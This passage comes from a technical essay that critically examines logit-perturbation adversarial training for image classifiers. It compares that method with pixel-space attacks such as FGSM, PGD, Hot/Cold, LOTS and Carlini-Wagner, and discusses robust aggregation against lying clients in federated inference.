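Qian and colleagues use that value as the threshold γ in their CIFAR-10 training runs and expect the rule to find most of the seed examples. They also describe the gaps in each group as Gaussian, and therefore symmetric around the mean. If so, the rule misses about half of the seed examples, roughly 1,150 of the 2,299, because their gaps are above the threshold.

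The rule also selects images that FGSM could not turn into adversarial examples. We can't calculate how many from the published means, but FGSM failed on three times as many images as it succeeded on, so even a small error rate matters. If 5% of the 6,883 images it failed on had gaps below 3.63, the rule would select 344 of them along with about 1,150 seed examples, and nearly a quarter of the selection would be wrong. Qian and colleagues tolerate such errors, as they tolerate ties.

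Whether an image counts as a seed example also depends on the attack, since PGD may find an adversarial example where FGSM fails. Even for a true seed example, the attack's success shows only that perturbing the input can produce some misclassified logit vector, not that it can produce z + Δ.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) test more directly whether a small gap means a short distance to the boundary. They prove that a gap threshold can perfectly separate vulnerable from robust images at every budget only if gap and distance rank the images in the same order. Suppose one image has a gap of 1 and lies 0.03 from the boundary, while another has a gap of 2 and lies 0.01 away. At a budget of ε = 0.02, only the image with the larger gap is vulnerable, but any threshold that flags it also flags the robust one. A Lipschitz constant does not prevent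 such reversals, because it only limits how large the gap can be at a given distance.

They then estimated the distances for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 in 32 networks trained for robustness, using an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point. The Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. It was 0.75 for a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. A threshold on the gap that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at ε = 8/255 also flagged 23% of the robust ones. For the network with the weakest correlation, the figure was 83%.

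These results support the gap as a rough guide in most robust networks, but Qian and colleagues calibrated their threshold on ordinary networks. Ngnawé and colleagues excluded ordinary networks because nearly every image in them is vulnerable at the usual budgets, which leaves few robust images to distinguish from vulnerable ones. For two robust networks with weak correlations, they trained a small additional network that used the last hidden layer's features to predict the distance. The correlations rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62, so the features contained information about distance that the gap did not.

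*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the gap as a common measure for choosing images in selective adversarial training.

### Equal gaps at unequal distances

The gap alone can't determine the distance. For example, two linear classifiers can both give the cat picture the logits (5, 3, 0) but require different pixel changes to produce a tie. If "dog" and "truck" have the same weights in each classifier and differ only in their constants, FGSM moves every pixel value in the direction that closes the gap between "cat" and "dog" fastest. The gap then falls by ε times the L1 norm of its gradient. If that norm is 100 in one classifier and 10 in the other, FGSM needs ε = 2/100 = 0.02 to produce a tie in the first and ε = 2/10 = 0.2 in the second, which are changes of about 5 and 51 to each pixel value on the usual scale of 0 to 255.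 The logit method computes the same Δ = (−1, +1, 0) for both.

z + Δ may also be unreachable for a picture that is easy to attack, because the runner-up's boundary is not always the nearest one in input space. Suppose the leads of "cat" over "dog" and "truck" are 2 and 5, and their gradients have L2 norms of 1 and 10, which puts the two boundaries at distances of 2 and 0.5. An attack with an L2 budget of 1 can change the prediction from "cat" to "truck", so the method correctly selects the picture as a seed example. But the same budget can reduce the lead over "dog" only from 2 to 1, so no permitted input can produce (4, 4, 0), the logit vector that the method pairs with the picture.

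Another difficulty is that the gap depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the last layer's weights W and constants b by ten changes the cat picture's logits to (50, 30, 0) and its gap to 20. Every other image's logits also grow tenfold, so the largest one stays the largest, no decision boundary moves, and each image is exactly as far from an error as before. With γ = 3.63, however, the training algorithm would have shifted the original logits but not the new ones. Dividing the last layer by ten instead reduces the gap to 0.2 and puts far more images below the threshold.

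The Lipschitz bound d/(√2·L) stays the same under this change because L also grows tenfold, but a fixed threshold on d doesn't adjust for the new scale. During training, larger gaps on correctly classified images lower the cross-entropy, and a network can enlarge them partly by scaling up its logits. A threshold measured on one trained network may therefore select quite different images in another, or in the same network after a few more passes through the training data.

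Dividing the gap by another difference between logits removes the dependence on scale. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) includes a loss that does this, the "difference of logits ratio", which divides the gap by the largest logit minus the third-largest and reverses the sign. For the cat picture, the ratio before the sign change is 2/5 = 0.4, and multiplying the logits by ten gives 20/50, which is also 0.4. But the two linear classifiers with gradient norms of 100 and 10 also both have a ratio of 0.4, although one needs ten times the budget of the other. A formula that uses only the logits can't capture this difference, because it comes from the input gradients.

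### Identical logits and different robustness

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, extend the same point from one picture to a whole data set. They start with a network that classifies handwritten digits. In natural images of this kind, the top left pixel is always 0. They add one unit to each hidden layer to pass this pixel's value p through the network unchanged, then add k·p to the logit of the class "0", where k is a number they choose.

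The corner pixel p is 0 in natural images, so the old and new networks compute identical logits for them. But if the logit of the predicted class exceeds that of "0" by 5 and k is 1,000, raising p just above 0.005, little more than one step on the 0 to 255 scale, makes the new network predict "0". The required change shrinks toward zero as k grows. No rule based only on the logits of natural images, or on perturbed versions of those logits, can distinguish the two networks.

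This network is artificial, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce it. Tanay and colleagues also altered a network trained on house numbers, changing the first layer's weights so that it responded strongly to 32 patterns that vary little among natural images. They did this without adding units or relying on an unused pixel. Test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, while the median L2 size of the adversarial perturbations fell from 1.5 to 0.067. This experiment is weaker evidence against the gap because equal accuracy does not imply identical logits, but it shows that the vulnerability can be hidden in a less contrived network.

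Adversarial training produces a related effect without deliberate tampering. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.5% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.5% to 74.0%. It also made the largest logits and the logit gaps smaller on average, so someone who compared the two networks by their gaps would wrongly conclude that the ordinary one was safer.

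Within an adversarially trained network, images with larger gaps withstand attacks more often, as expected. The gap can therefore help rank images within one network, but it can mislead when used to compare networks. Seguin and colleagues found that the gaps in their robust networks cluster near zero and seldom exceed five, so a threshold of 3.63 would probably select most images, including many that resist attack. Because training keeps changing the network's weights, the threshold would also need to be measured again to stay meaningful, and each measurement requires an attack on real inputs.

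## How does changing the logits compare with FGSM and PGD?

FGSM and PGD change an image, from which the network computes new logits. Qian and colleagues change two of the logits directly, without computing a new image. The table compares the three methods as Qian and colleagues apply them in adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| | FGSM | PGD | Logit perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The pixel values, in one step | The pixel values, in K smaller steps | The logits of the correct class and the runner-up |
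| What the limit measures | The largest change to any pixel value (ε) | The largest change to any pixel value (ε) | The largest logit gap that the method will close (γ) |
| Gradients needed for the change | One, back to the pixels | K, back to the pixels | None |
| What the method guarantees | An image within the budget | An image within the budget | A tie between the top two classes, if the gap is below γ |
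| What may still be missing | An error | An error | An error, and an image that produces the logits |
| Can a person look at the result? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can another network classify it? | Yes | Yes | No |

FGSM and PGD always return an image within the budget, but the network may still classify that image correctly. At ε = 0.01, FGSM failed on 6,883 of the 9,182 CIFAR-10 images in the experiment that set the threshold γ. With a high enough γ, the logit shift would produce a tie for every one of those images. It would do the same for any correctly classified image in any network, including a network that no input attack could fool. The success rate of FGSM or PGD therefore gives some information about a network's robustness, while the success rate of the logit shift gives none.

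The limits also have different units, since ε is a pixel intensity and γ is a difference between class scores. With γ = 3.63, neither logit moves by more than about 1.8. No fixed rule converts this into pixel values, because the conversion depends on the network's gradients at each image, so the methods cannot be compared at equal limits.

A person can look at a cat picture that PGD has altered and confirm that it still shows a cat, so the answer "dog" is wrong. No one can check the logit vector (4, 4, 0) this way. The vector also can't be used to test a second network, because that network expects pixels. Feeding it into the second network's softmax would give the same probabilities as before, because the softmax has no weights.

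### The cost of one training update

Most of the computation in training goes into forward and backward passes. Logit perturbation uses one pair of passes per batch, as ordinary training does. FGSM uses one pair to find the pixel changes and another to train on the changed images. PGD with K steps uses K + 1 pairs.

Qian and colleagues also timed "Fast" adversarial training, which takes one FGSM-like step from a random starting point and so uses two pairs of forward and backward passes. Logit perturbation uses one pair, so a method that uses n pairs is predicted to take n times as long to train.

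| Method | CIFAR-10 time | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio | ImageNet (100 classes) time | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit perturbation | 2.86 min | 1 | 1 | 4.25 h | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 7.63 min | 2 | 2.7 | 12.54 h | 2 | 3.0 |
| Fast | 7.73 min | 2 | 2.7 | 15.59 h | 2 | 3.7 |
| PGD (K = 7; K = 4) | 17.37 min | 8 | 6.1 | 53.45 h | 5 | 12.6 |

The measured ratio for PGD on ImageNet, about 12.6, is two and a half times the predicted 5. Work that all four methods share, such as loading images, adds the same amount to each method's running time and so pulls the ratios toward 1. That could explain why PGD on CIFAR-10 came in at 6.1 instead of 8, but it can't explain the excess on ImageNet. The attack's backward passes should also take slightly less time than those of training, since an attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights.

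The times for FGSM and PGD are also inconsistent with each other. On ImageNet, PGD took 53.45 hours, but four FGSM attack steps would take only 50.2 hours even if the single step had used all 12.54 hours of the FGSM run. Something other than the number of passes must have slowed the PGD run, perhaps the code or other work on the server. Qian and colleagues say their method is faster because it avoids computing input gradients. Based on the number of passes, it should save about half the time compared with FGSM or Fast, less than the 63% and 73% they report compared with Fast.

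They also found that their method's training time rose with γ, steeply on CIFAR-10 until γ reached about 6. They attribute this to the method shifting the logits of more images when the threshold is higher. But shifting two of an image's ten logits should take almost no time, and every image goes through one forward and one backward pass whether or not its logits are shifted. The program may have processed the images one at a time, as the published steps do, or treated images above the threshold differently from those steps.

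Choosing the threshold γ also takes time. For CIFAR-10, Qian and colleagues first trained an ordinary network for 15 passes through the data and attacked it with FGSM. They don't state whether their timings include these steps. The four passes of logit-perturbation training took 2.86 minutes, so 15 ordinary passes at the same speed would take about 10.7 minutes. The total, roughly 13.6 minutes, would be longer than FGSM or Fast training but shorter than PGD. On ImageNet, 20 preliminary passes would add about 5.7 hours, bringing the total to 9.9 hours, still less than FGSM's 12.54 hours. Someone who trains many networks could reuse one threshold, or skip the measurement and use the rule of thumb of picking a value between 2 and 4.

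Training can also save passes while still using the pixel gradient. Qian and colleagues describe "Free" adversarial training, which uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the pixel changes. Their table of timings does not include this method.

### How far input attacks move the logits

The logit shift stops at a tie, while an attack on the pixels can go much further. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, show a photograph of an arctic fox that ResNet-50, a common image network, classifies correctly. Its largest logit is about 20 and the next about 5. They altered the photograph in three ways to make the network answer "radio":

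| Image | Largest logit | Second-largest logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("arctic fox") | about 20 | about 5 | 0.99 |
| First altered version ("radio") | about 100 | about 10 | 1 |
| Second altered version ("radio") | about 500 | about 12 | 1 |
| Third altered version ("radio") | about 4,000 | about 40 | 1 |

The differences among the altered versions disappear after the softmax. A lead of 90 makes the second class about 10⁻³⁹ times as probable as the first, so the program already reports a confidence of 1, and a lead of 3,960 can't raise it. By contrast, the training algorithm of Qian and colleagues would not change the original logits, because the gap of 15 is far above their ImageNet threshold of 2.0. Without a threshold, it would move both logits to 12.5.

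Ozbulak and colleagues produced 1,000 adversarial images with 100 optimisation steps each. They used an iterated form of FGSM and, separately, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, set to seek a logit lead of 40. With both attacks, the confidence reached about 100% within a few steps, but the largest logit kept growing. Many attacks behave this way because they don't stop at the first error. PGD, for example, runs for a fixed number of steps and increases the loss as far as it can within the perturbation budget.

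Logits this large can reveal an attack. For each class, Ozbulak and colleagues set a limit based on the spread of logits among ordinary training images, and they flagged any image that exceeded it. They could set the limits high enough to avoid flagging any genuine image in their data. But they concede that an attacker who knows the limits can keep the logits below them. So although input attacks often produce extreme logits, they can succeed without them.

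In *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) measured the average of all 1,000 logits for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. After a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 16/255, the average was higher for most images. The logit shift of Qian and colleagues can't raise the average, because its two changes cancel out. However, the average is a poor measure of the gap. Adding a positive constant to every logit raises the average without changing the prediction, and one very large logit also raises it.

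Li and colleagues' second experiment gives better evidence that PGD changes more than the top two logits. They trained a small network to recover the original class from the 1,000 logits alone. For 1,000 images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, PGD reduced accuracy to zero and the small network restored it to 75.4%. The small network relied heavily on the logits of a few "supporting classes", such as "manhole cover", whatever the image showed. When these logits were lowered by 20 beforehand, it almost always failed. PGD evidently changes the logits of unrelated classes in a recognisable pattern, while the two-logit shift would leave those logits unchanged.

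Some of this pattern may arise because PGD uses the correct label to decide which score to push down, so the images it produces can contain information about the label that the network did not have. With another network, DenseNet-121, the corrected accuracy on attacked images was 88.29%, higher than the network's 74.47% on unaltered images. Li and colleagues compare this result to "label leaking", an effect that earlier researchers had found only with single-step attacks.

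The pattern also depends on the attack. A correction network trained on DeepFool, which stops just past the nearest decision boundary, recovered 76.1% of DeepFool images but none of the PGD images. For DeepFool, the most important supporting class was always the correct class, which is plausible near a tie, where the correct class is still a close second. DeepFool logits should therefore be more similar than PGD logits to the vectors that Qian and colleagues train on. They point out that PGD images may lie far beyond the boundary, and they consider their own smaller shift an advantage because it disturbs the boundary less.

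### From a direction in the logits to a change in the pixels

Every gradient attack on the input includes a choice about the logits. The attack decides how it would like each score to change, and backpropagation turns this wish into a direction for the pixels. If vₖ is the desired change in the logit of class k, the pixel direction is

g = Σₖ vₖ ∇ₓzₖ

where ∇ₓzₖ is the gradient of that logit with respect to the input. One backward pass that starts from v at the logits computes g. The attacks differ in how they choose v, and in how they use g afterwards. For the cat picture, with logits (5, 3, 0) for "cat", "dog" and "truck", an attack toward "dog" could start from any of these vectors:

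| Method | v for "cat", "dog", "truck" |
|---|---|
| FGSM and the first step of PGD, with cross-entropy (any wrong class) | (−0.124, 0.118, 0.006) |
| Reducing the logit gap | (−1, +1, 0) |
| Hot/Cold | (−5, +3, 0) |
| LOTS with a target of 100 for "dog" and −100 for the rest | (−105, +97, −100) |

The second vector is Qian and colleagues' Δ, which they add to the logits without calculating g. For this picture, cross-entropy gives a vector with nearly the same direction as the one from the logit gap, but about one-eighth as long. FGSM uses only the signs of g, so the difference in length doesn't affect it.

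### Hot/Cold

Several attacks make the choice in logit space explicit. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, introduced the Hot/Cold method to obtain many different adversarial images from one original. They select a "hot" class to move toward and treat the current class as "cold". They then build the vector

v_hot = |z_hot|, v_cold = −z_cold, and vₖ = 0 for every other class

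Like Qian and colleagues, they call the logits the "penultimate layer". After backpropagating v to the pixels, they move the image along the resulting direction in growing steps until the predicted class changes. A binary search then finds the smallest step that still changes the class after every pixel value is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 255. The final image is therefore a valid picture that the network misclassifies.

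Hot/Cold gives a direction for every wrong class, while FGSM gives only one per image. ResNet-152 classified a perturbed picture of a goldfish as a "bee" when the hot class was the most similar class by score, and as a "cock" when the hot class was the thirteenth most similar. Choosing a hot class does not guarantee that the network will assign the image to it, because the image may enter another class's region first.

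*Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) tested Hot/Cold on a larger scale, with 10,000 images and eight deep networks. It used only the most similar class as the hot class, and compared the method with FGSM and a variant that keeps the gradient's values instead of just their signs. All three methods had high success rates.

Rozsa and colleagues also fine-tuned LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, on Hot/Cold images for all nine wrong digits, after enlarging each pixel change by 5%. The error on a set of 70,000 adversarial images fell from 64.21% to 14.85%, compared with 31.06% after fine-tuning on FGSM images. Fine-tuning on Hot/Cold images also reduced the error on ordinary test digits from 0.937% to 0.673%.

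The comparison favours Hot/Cold because 12 of the 14 kinds of image in the adversarial test set came from versions of that method. The researchers also made the test images with the original networks, not the fine-tuned ones, so the result does not show how well the fine-tuned networks would withstand a white-box attack.

### LOTS and the representations of a guide image

Hot/Cold computes one direction, while the logits optimized targeting system (LOTS) corrects its course after every step. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, let the attacker choose a complete target vector t for the logits and minimise

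½‖t − f(x′)‖₂²

where f(x′) is the logit vector of the altered image x′. The desired change in the logits at each step is the remaining difference, v = t − f(x′). LOTS scales the pixel direction so that no value changes by more than one unit on the scale from 0 to 255, takes a step, computes the new logits and repeats. It stops when the network assigns the image to the target class, or gives up after 500 steps.

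The experiment used eight photographs, two regular patterns and two images of random noise. For each image, the researchers tried to make GoogLeNet, a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, predict each of the other 999. They used two kinds of target logits. The first sets the logit of the desired class to 100 and all others to −100. The second is the average logit vector of correctly classified training images from the desired class.

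They also replaced the softmax with Openmax, a layer that compares an input's logits with these class averages and can answer "unknown". The following ranges give the lowest and highest success rates among the twelve images:

| Target for the logits | Softmax | Openmax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and −100 | 99.0–100% | 64.5–91.0% |
| Average vector of the desired class | 95.0–100% | 94.7–100% |

The extreme target often failed against Openmax, because Openmax checks whether the logits look typical of a class. Using the class averages as the target defeated this check nearly every time. The choice of logit target therefore matters when a system uses the logits for more than finding the largest. The changes to the photographs were hardly visible. The average similarity score was at least 0.988 in every setting, on a measure where identical images score 1.

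These success rates don't measure how close the logits came to t, because LOTS stops as soon as the network gives the desired answer. The network can classify an image as "dog" long before the logits reach 100 for "dog" and −100 for everything else. The experiment therefore shows that pixel changes can move the logits toward many targets, but not that pixel changes can produce any chosen logit vector.

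LOTS could still test the assumption that Qian and colleagues leave unchecked. For the cat picture, the target would be t = (4, 4, 0), and LOTS would search for an image within the budget that brings the objective to zero. Finding one would show that the tied vector is reachable, but a failed search would not show that it is unreachable, because the search might have missed a suitable image. The first desired change would be t − z = (−1, +1, 0), the same Δ that the logit method adds directly. Each step of the test would need a forward and a backward pass, so running it on every training image would remove the logit method's speed advantage.

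Sabour and colleagues took their targets from real images. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, their attack starts with a source image x and a target image x_t from another class. It searches for an altered image x′ whose values at a chosen layer l resemble those of x_t, while each pixel stays within ε of the source:

minimise ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x_t)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

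Here f_l is the output of layer l. The attack needs a second picture but no target label. Rozsa and colleagues note that it uses L-BFGS, which takes a lot of computation, whereas LOTS uses plain gradient steps.

The attack succeeded against four networks (CaffeNet, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a version of VGG) on ImageNet and on Places205, a collection of scenes. To see what the altered internal values represented, Sabour and colleagues converted them back into pictures with a separate inversion method. The pictures resembled the target images, although the altered inputs still looked like the sources. Their target values have an advantage over z + Δ because at least one input, the target image, is certain to produce them. The only unknown is how closely an image near the source can match them.

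### The logit gap as a guide for input attacks

Carlini and Wagner use the logit gap to search for the smallest pixel change that causes an error. For a target class t, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

with

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i − z_t, −κ )

Here f is a loss, not the network, and the logits are those of the altered image x′. The first term of the objective keeps the change small. The second is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, weighted by the constant c. κ ≥ 0 sets how far the target's logit must exceed all the others before the loss stops falling.

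*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks, gives a version for attackers who accept any wrong class:

max( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i + κ, 0 )

With κ = 0, this loss equals the logit gap d while the correct class leads, and is zero otherwise. For the cat picture, it starts at 2. While the loss is positive, reducing it means lowering "cat" and raising "dog" at equal rates, which is the direction of Δ. After a tie, only the distance term remains, and it pulls the image back toward the original, so the search settles close to the decision boundary. Setting κ = 1 requires "dog" to lead by 1, so κ acts like a margin m added to the logit shift.

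The two methods thus have the same goal for the logits, but Carlini and Wagner need more computation because they have to find an actual image that meets it. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and search over w, which can be any number. They choose c by binary search. In their comparison of loss functions, each attack tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps per image, far more than seven-step PGD.

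Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on 1,000 handwritten digits with randomly chosen target classes. The logit-gap loss and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, with average L2 changes of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. A similar loss using the gap between probabilities instead of logits succeeded in only 44% of cases. This loss and two others built on probabilities succeeded less often than cross-entropy, although Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven.

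They explain the difference by following a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version. Along this line, the target's logit changes almost linearly (correlation above 0.9), so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. A value of c large enough to move the image off the flat part is far too large on the steep part, where the search moves quickly toward misclassification without keeping the change small.

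A flat loss can also stop an attack completely. Multiplying the cat picture's logits by ten gives (50, 30, 0), and the cross-entropy drops to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this loss to zero, although the picture is no further from the boundary than before. The gradient of the logit gap with respect to the logits is the same size whatever the gap. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) analyses this "zero loss" problem. With the logit-gap loss, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image for two small CIFAR-10 networks. The paper recommends using logits rather than softmax outputs or cross-entropy for such attacks.

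The problem had misled researchers about a defence called defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a constant during training. Earlier attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded 100% of the time on distilled networks, because the defence had made the errors harder to find without removing them.

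Current attacks still rely on the logit gap. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, an April 2026 conference paper by Al-Najjar and Jelasity, studies Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD is part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing defences. It can maximise either cross-entropy or the difference of logits ratio (DLR), the version of the logit gap that does not depend on the logits' scale.

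Their Variant A computes its initial gradient with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. Variant A+ adds a few opening steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class. They also ran a targeted attack, which tries several wrong classes in turn. The next table shows the accuracy of adversarially trained networks of one design under 100-step attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

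| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% | 272 s |
| APGD with DLR | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% | 276 s |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 39.00% | 31.44% | 276 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 38.94% | 31.40% | 275 s |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% | 1,938 s |

On Tiny ImageNet, replacing cross-entropy with DLR exposed errors on almost 5% more of the images. Using cross-entropy first and then DLR helped further, but in the tests on these networks, using DLR first and then cross-entropy was weaker than DLR alone. Changing the loss added only about 1% to the running time on CIFAR-10, because a calculation on ten logits takes very little time compared with 100 passes back to the pixels.

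## Who could attack a system by changing its logits?

Attackers can change a picture or its logits for the same purpose, such as making a system answer "dog" for a cat, but the two attacks require different access. To attack through the input, someone needs only to submit a picture or put an object in front of a camera. An attacker who wants to replace the logits z with z + Δ has to tamper with the system after the network has computed them, for example by altering the program, its memory or a message that carries the logits to another machine.

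### Direct access to the scores

Unrestricted access of this kind makes the attack trivial. For the cat picture, with logits (5, 3, 0) for "cat", "dog" and "truck", the attacker could write (0, 100, 0), and the softmax would give "dog" a probability of practically 1. The attacker doesn't need gradients, the weights or the picture. Finding the smallest sufficient change, (−1, +1, 0), offers no advantage to someone who can write any numbers. The attacker could even ignore the logits and overwrite the final answer. The attack is worth studying only if the size of the change is limited, or if a later step checks the scores or combines them with others.

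A pixel budget is meant to ensure that a person still sees the same thing after the change. A logit budget can't serve this purpose, because changing the logits doesn't change the picture. Someone looking at the picture can't detect a logit change of any size, whether 0.01 or 1,000, and "cat" remains the correct label. Looking at the logits doesn't help much either, since (5, 3, 0) and (3, 5, 0) both look like ordinary output.

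A limit on the logits can still be based on something other than human perception. For example, an operator could reject unusually large scores, as Ozbulak and colleagues do to detect input attacks. This would catch the logits (0, 100, 0) but probably not (3, 5, 0). More useful limits come from the system's design, such as how many of its score vectors the attacker controls.

Qian and colleagues perturb the logits only during training, to make the network resist changes to its input. They do not assume an attacker with access to the logits, and the threshold γ does not restrict an adversary.

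In some systems, however, class scores cross a trust boundary, a point where one party receives data from another party it can't fully trust. Some language-model services let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. In other systems, several parties each run a model and send their scores to a common server.

### Federated inference with lying clients

In federated inference, several clients, such as companies or hospitals, keep their trained models to themselves. A server sends each query to all of them and combines their answers. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when some of the answers are false. Each of n clients should return the probabilities its model computes, but up to f of them, where f is less than half of n, may instead return any probability vector. The server doesn't know which clients these are, and they can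 change from one query to the next.

These attackers have much less power than someone who can write to the server's memory. Each client sends a probability vector, whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1, so it can't give any class more than 1, however large its logits are. If the server averaged raw logits instead, a single client could send a logit of one million for "dog" and outweigh all the others.

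The simplest aggregation rule averages the clients' probability vectors and picks the class with the highest average. Suppose the correct class is "cat", and 13 honest clients each report 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", while four liars each report 1 for "dog". The totals are 7.8 for "cat" and 9.2 for "dog", so the server picks "dog". If f of the n clients lie and all report 1 for the runner-up, they succeed whenever the correct class's average lead among honest clients is less than f/(n − f), which is 4/13, or about 0.31, in this example.

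A trimmed mean is harder to manipulate. For each class, it discards the f highest and the f lowest values and averages the rest. In the example, it discards all four false values for each class and returns 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". This works well because the honest clients agree. Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean gives the same answer as the average of all n true vectors, whatever the liars send, if

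margin ≥ 2 · (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) · σ

The margin is the top class's lead in that average, σ is the standard deviation of the clients' true probabilities for the class on which they disagree most, and κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)). With n = 17 and f = 4, κ is about 3.85 and the condition becomes margin ≥ 5.6σ. A margin of 0.28 is enough when σ = 0.05, but σ = 0.2 would require a margin of 1.12, which is impossible because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The guarantee therefore covers only queries on which the clients largely agree, although the trimmed mean may also give the right answer on others.

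Staying close to the true average does not guarantee the same answer. For example, the vectors (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) are only 0.014 apart but lead to different answers.

### Training the server on false scores

Dhasade and colleagues' own defence replaces the fixed rule with a small trained network called a DeepSet. Its first part converts each client's vector into features. The server averages these features across clients, and the second part converts the average into class probabilities. The order of the clients doesn't affect the result, so training only has to consider which clients lie. With 17 clients and up to four liars, there are 3,213 possible sets of liars, compared with 61,489 ordered selections. Each training step samples 300 of these sets.

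For each sampled set, the program gives the liars random logits and adjusts them over 50 steps to make them more harmful. Each step applies the softmax, computes the aggregator's loss and moves the false logits along the sign of the gradient. The program then trains the aggregator to answer correctly despite the most harmful vectors it has found.

This is adversarial training on perturbed logits, but here an attacker can make the perturbations. The aggregator takes the clients' scores as input, and a lying client can send any probability vector that the training produces. By contrast, the vectors Qian and colleagues train on may not be ones that any permitted picture could produce.

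When the trained aggregator is in use, the server replaces the plain average of the features with a trimmed mean. Dhasade and colleagues call the complete method DeepSet-TM and test it against six attacks:

- In logit flipping, each liar multiplies its own probability vector by −2. The published formula produces negative entries, which the stated threat model doesn't allow.
- In the strongest inverted attack (SIA), each liar gives probability 1 to the most probable wrong class. One version uses the liar's own scores to find this class, and another uses the server's combined scores.
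- In the loss maximization attack (LMA), the liars support the class that the server considers least likely.
- In the class prior attack (CPA), they support the class least similar to the server's top choice.
- In the PGD attack, they use the aggregator's gradients to search for the most harmful vectors. The search uses a loss from Carlini and Wagner that concentrates on the two leading classes.

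The main experiments used 17 clients with unequal shares of the data, four of them malicious. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Every row of the table except the last gives the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks.

| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.6% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Median for each class | 27.8% | 41.7% | 53.2% |
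| Geometric median | 25.4% | 39.0% | 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepSet-TM | 48.2% | 49.6% | 77.5% |
| DeepSet-TM with no liars | 70.5% | 79.6% | 86.2% |

DeepSet-TM is between 4.7 and 22.2 percentage points more accurate than the best fixed rule, but four adversaries still reduce its accuracy by 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.

The runner-up class matters here, as it does in the logit shift. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 58.7% when the attackers supported the server's least likely class and 42.7% when they supported its most likely wrong class.

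The DeepSet-TM figures are the worst results among six attacks, so a stronger attack might reduce them further. On AG-News, PGD left accuracy at 83.2%, while CPA, which follows a fixed rule, reduced it to 77.5%. PGD could have chosen practically the same vectors as CPA, so its search evidently missed some of the most harmful ones. Dhasade and colleagues found that tripling the number of PGD steps did not reduce accuracy, but the extra steps may lead to the same poor solutions.

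DeepSet-TM also isn't always the best choice. When the clients' data differed more, it kept only 46.6% accuracy against LMA on CIFAR-10, while the geometric median kept 55.6%.

Much of the defended DeepSet's advantage over an undefended one comes from trimming alone. In the CIFAR-100 test with the most unequal data, the undefended DeepSet had 30.8% accuracy under the worst of the five attacks other than PGD. The trimmed mean raised this to 55.0%, adversarial training to 54.1%, and both together to 56.7%. Trimming adds nothing to the training time, while adversarial training increased it on CIFAR-10 from about one minute to 86 minutes. Dhasade and colleagues left PGD out of this comparison because it had already been used in the adversarial training.

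They also tested CoPuR, an earlier defence that tries to repair the clients' raw logits before combining them. Without liars, CoPuR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.0%, slightly higher than DeepSet-TM's. But it fell almost to chance when the liars multiplied their flipped logits by 16 instead of 1, or when four clients lied instead of one, while DeepSet-TM's accuracy remained stable. The two methods differ in several ways, but the result fits the expectation that unbounded logits give a liar more influence than probabilities do.

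### False scores in federated distillation

In federated distillation, each client uses its own model to predict the classes of a shared set of public images, and the server trains a network on the combined predictions. A false score from a client can therefore affect the network's weights and its later predictions on other inputs.

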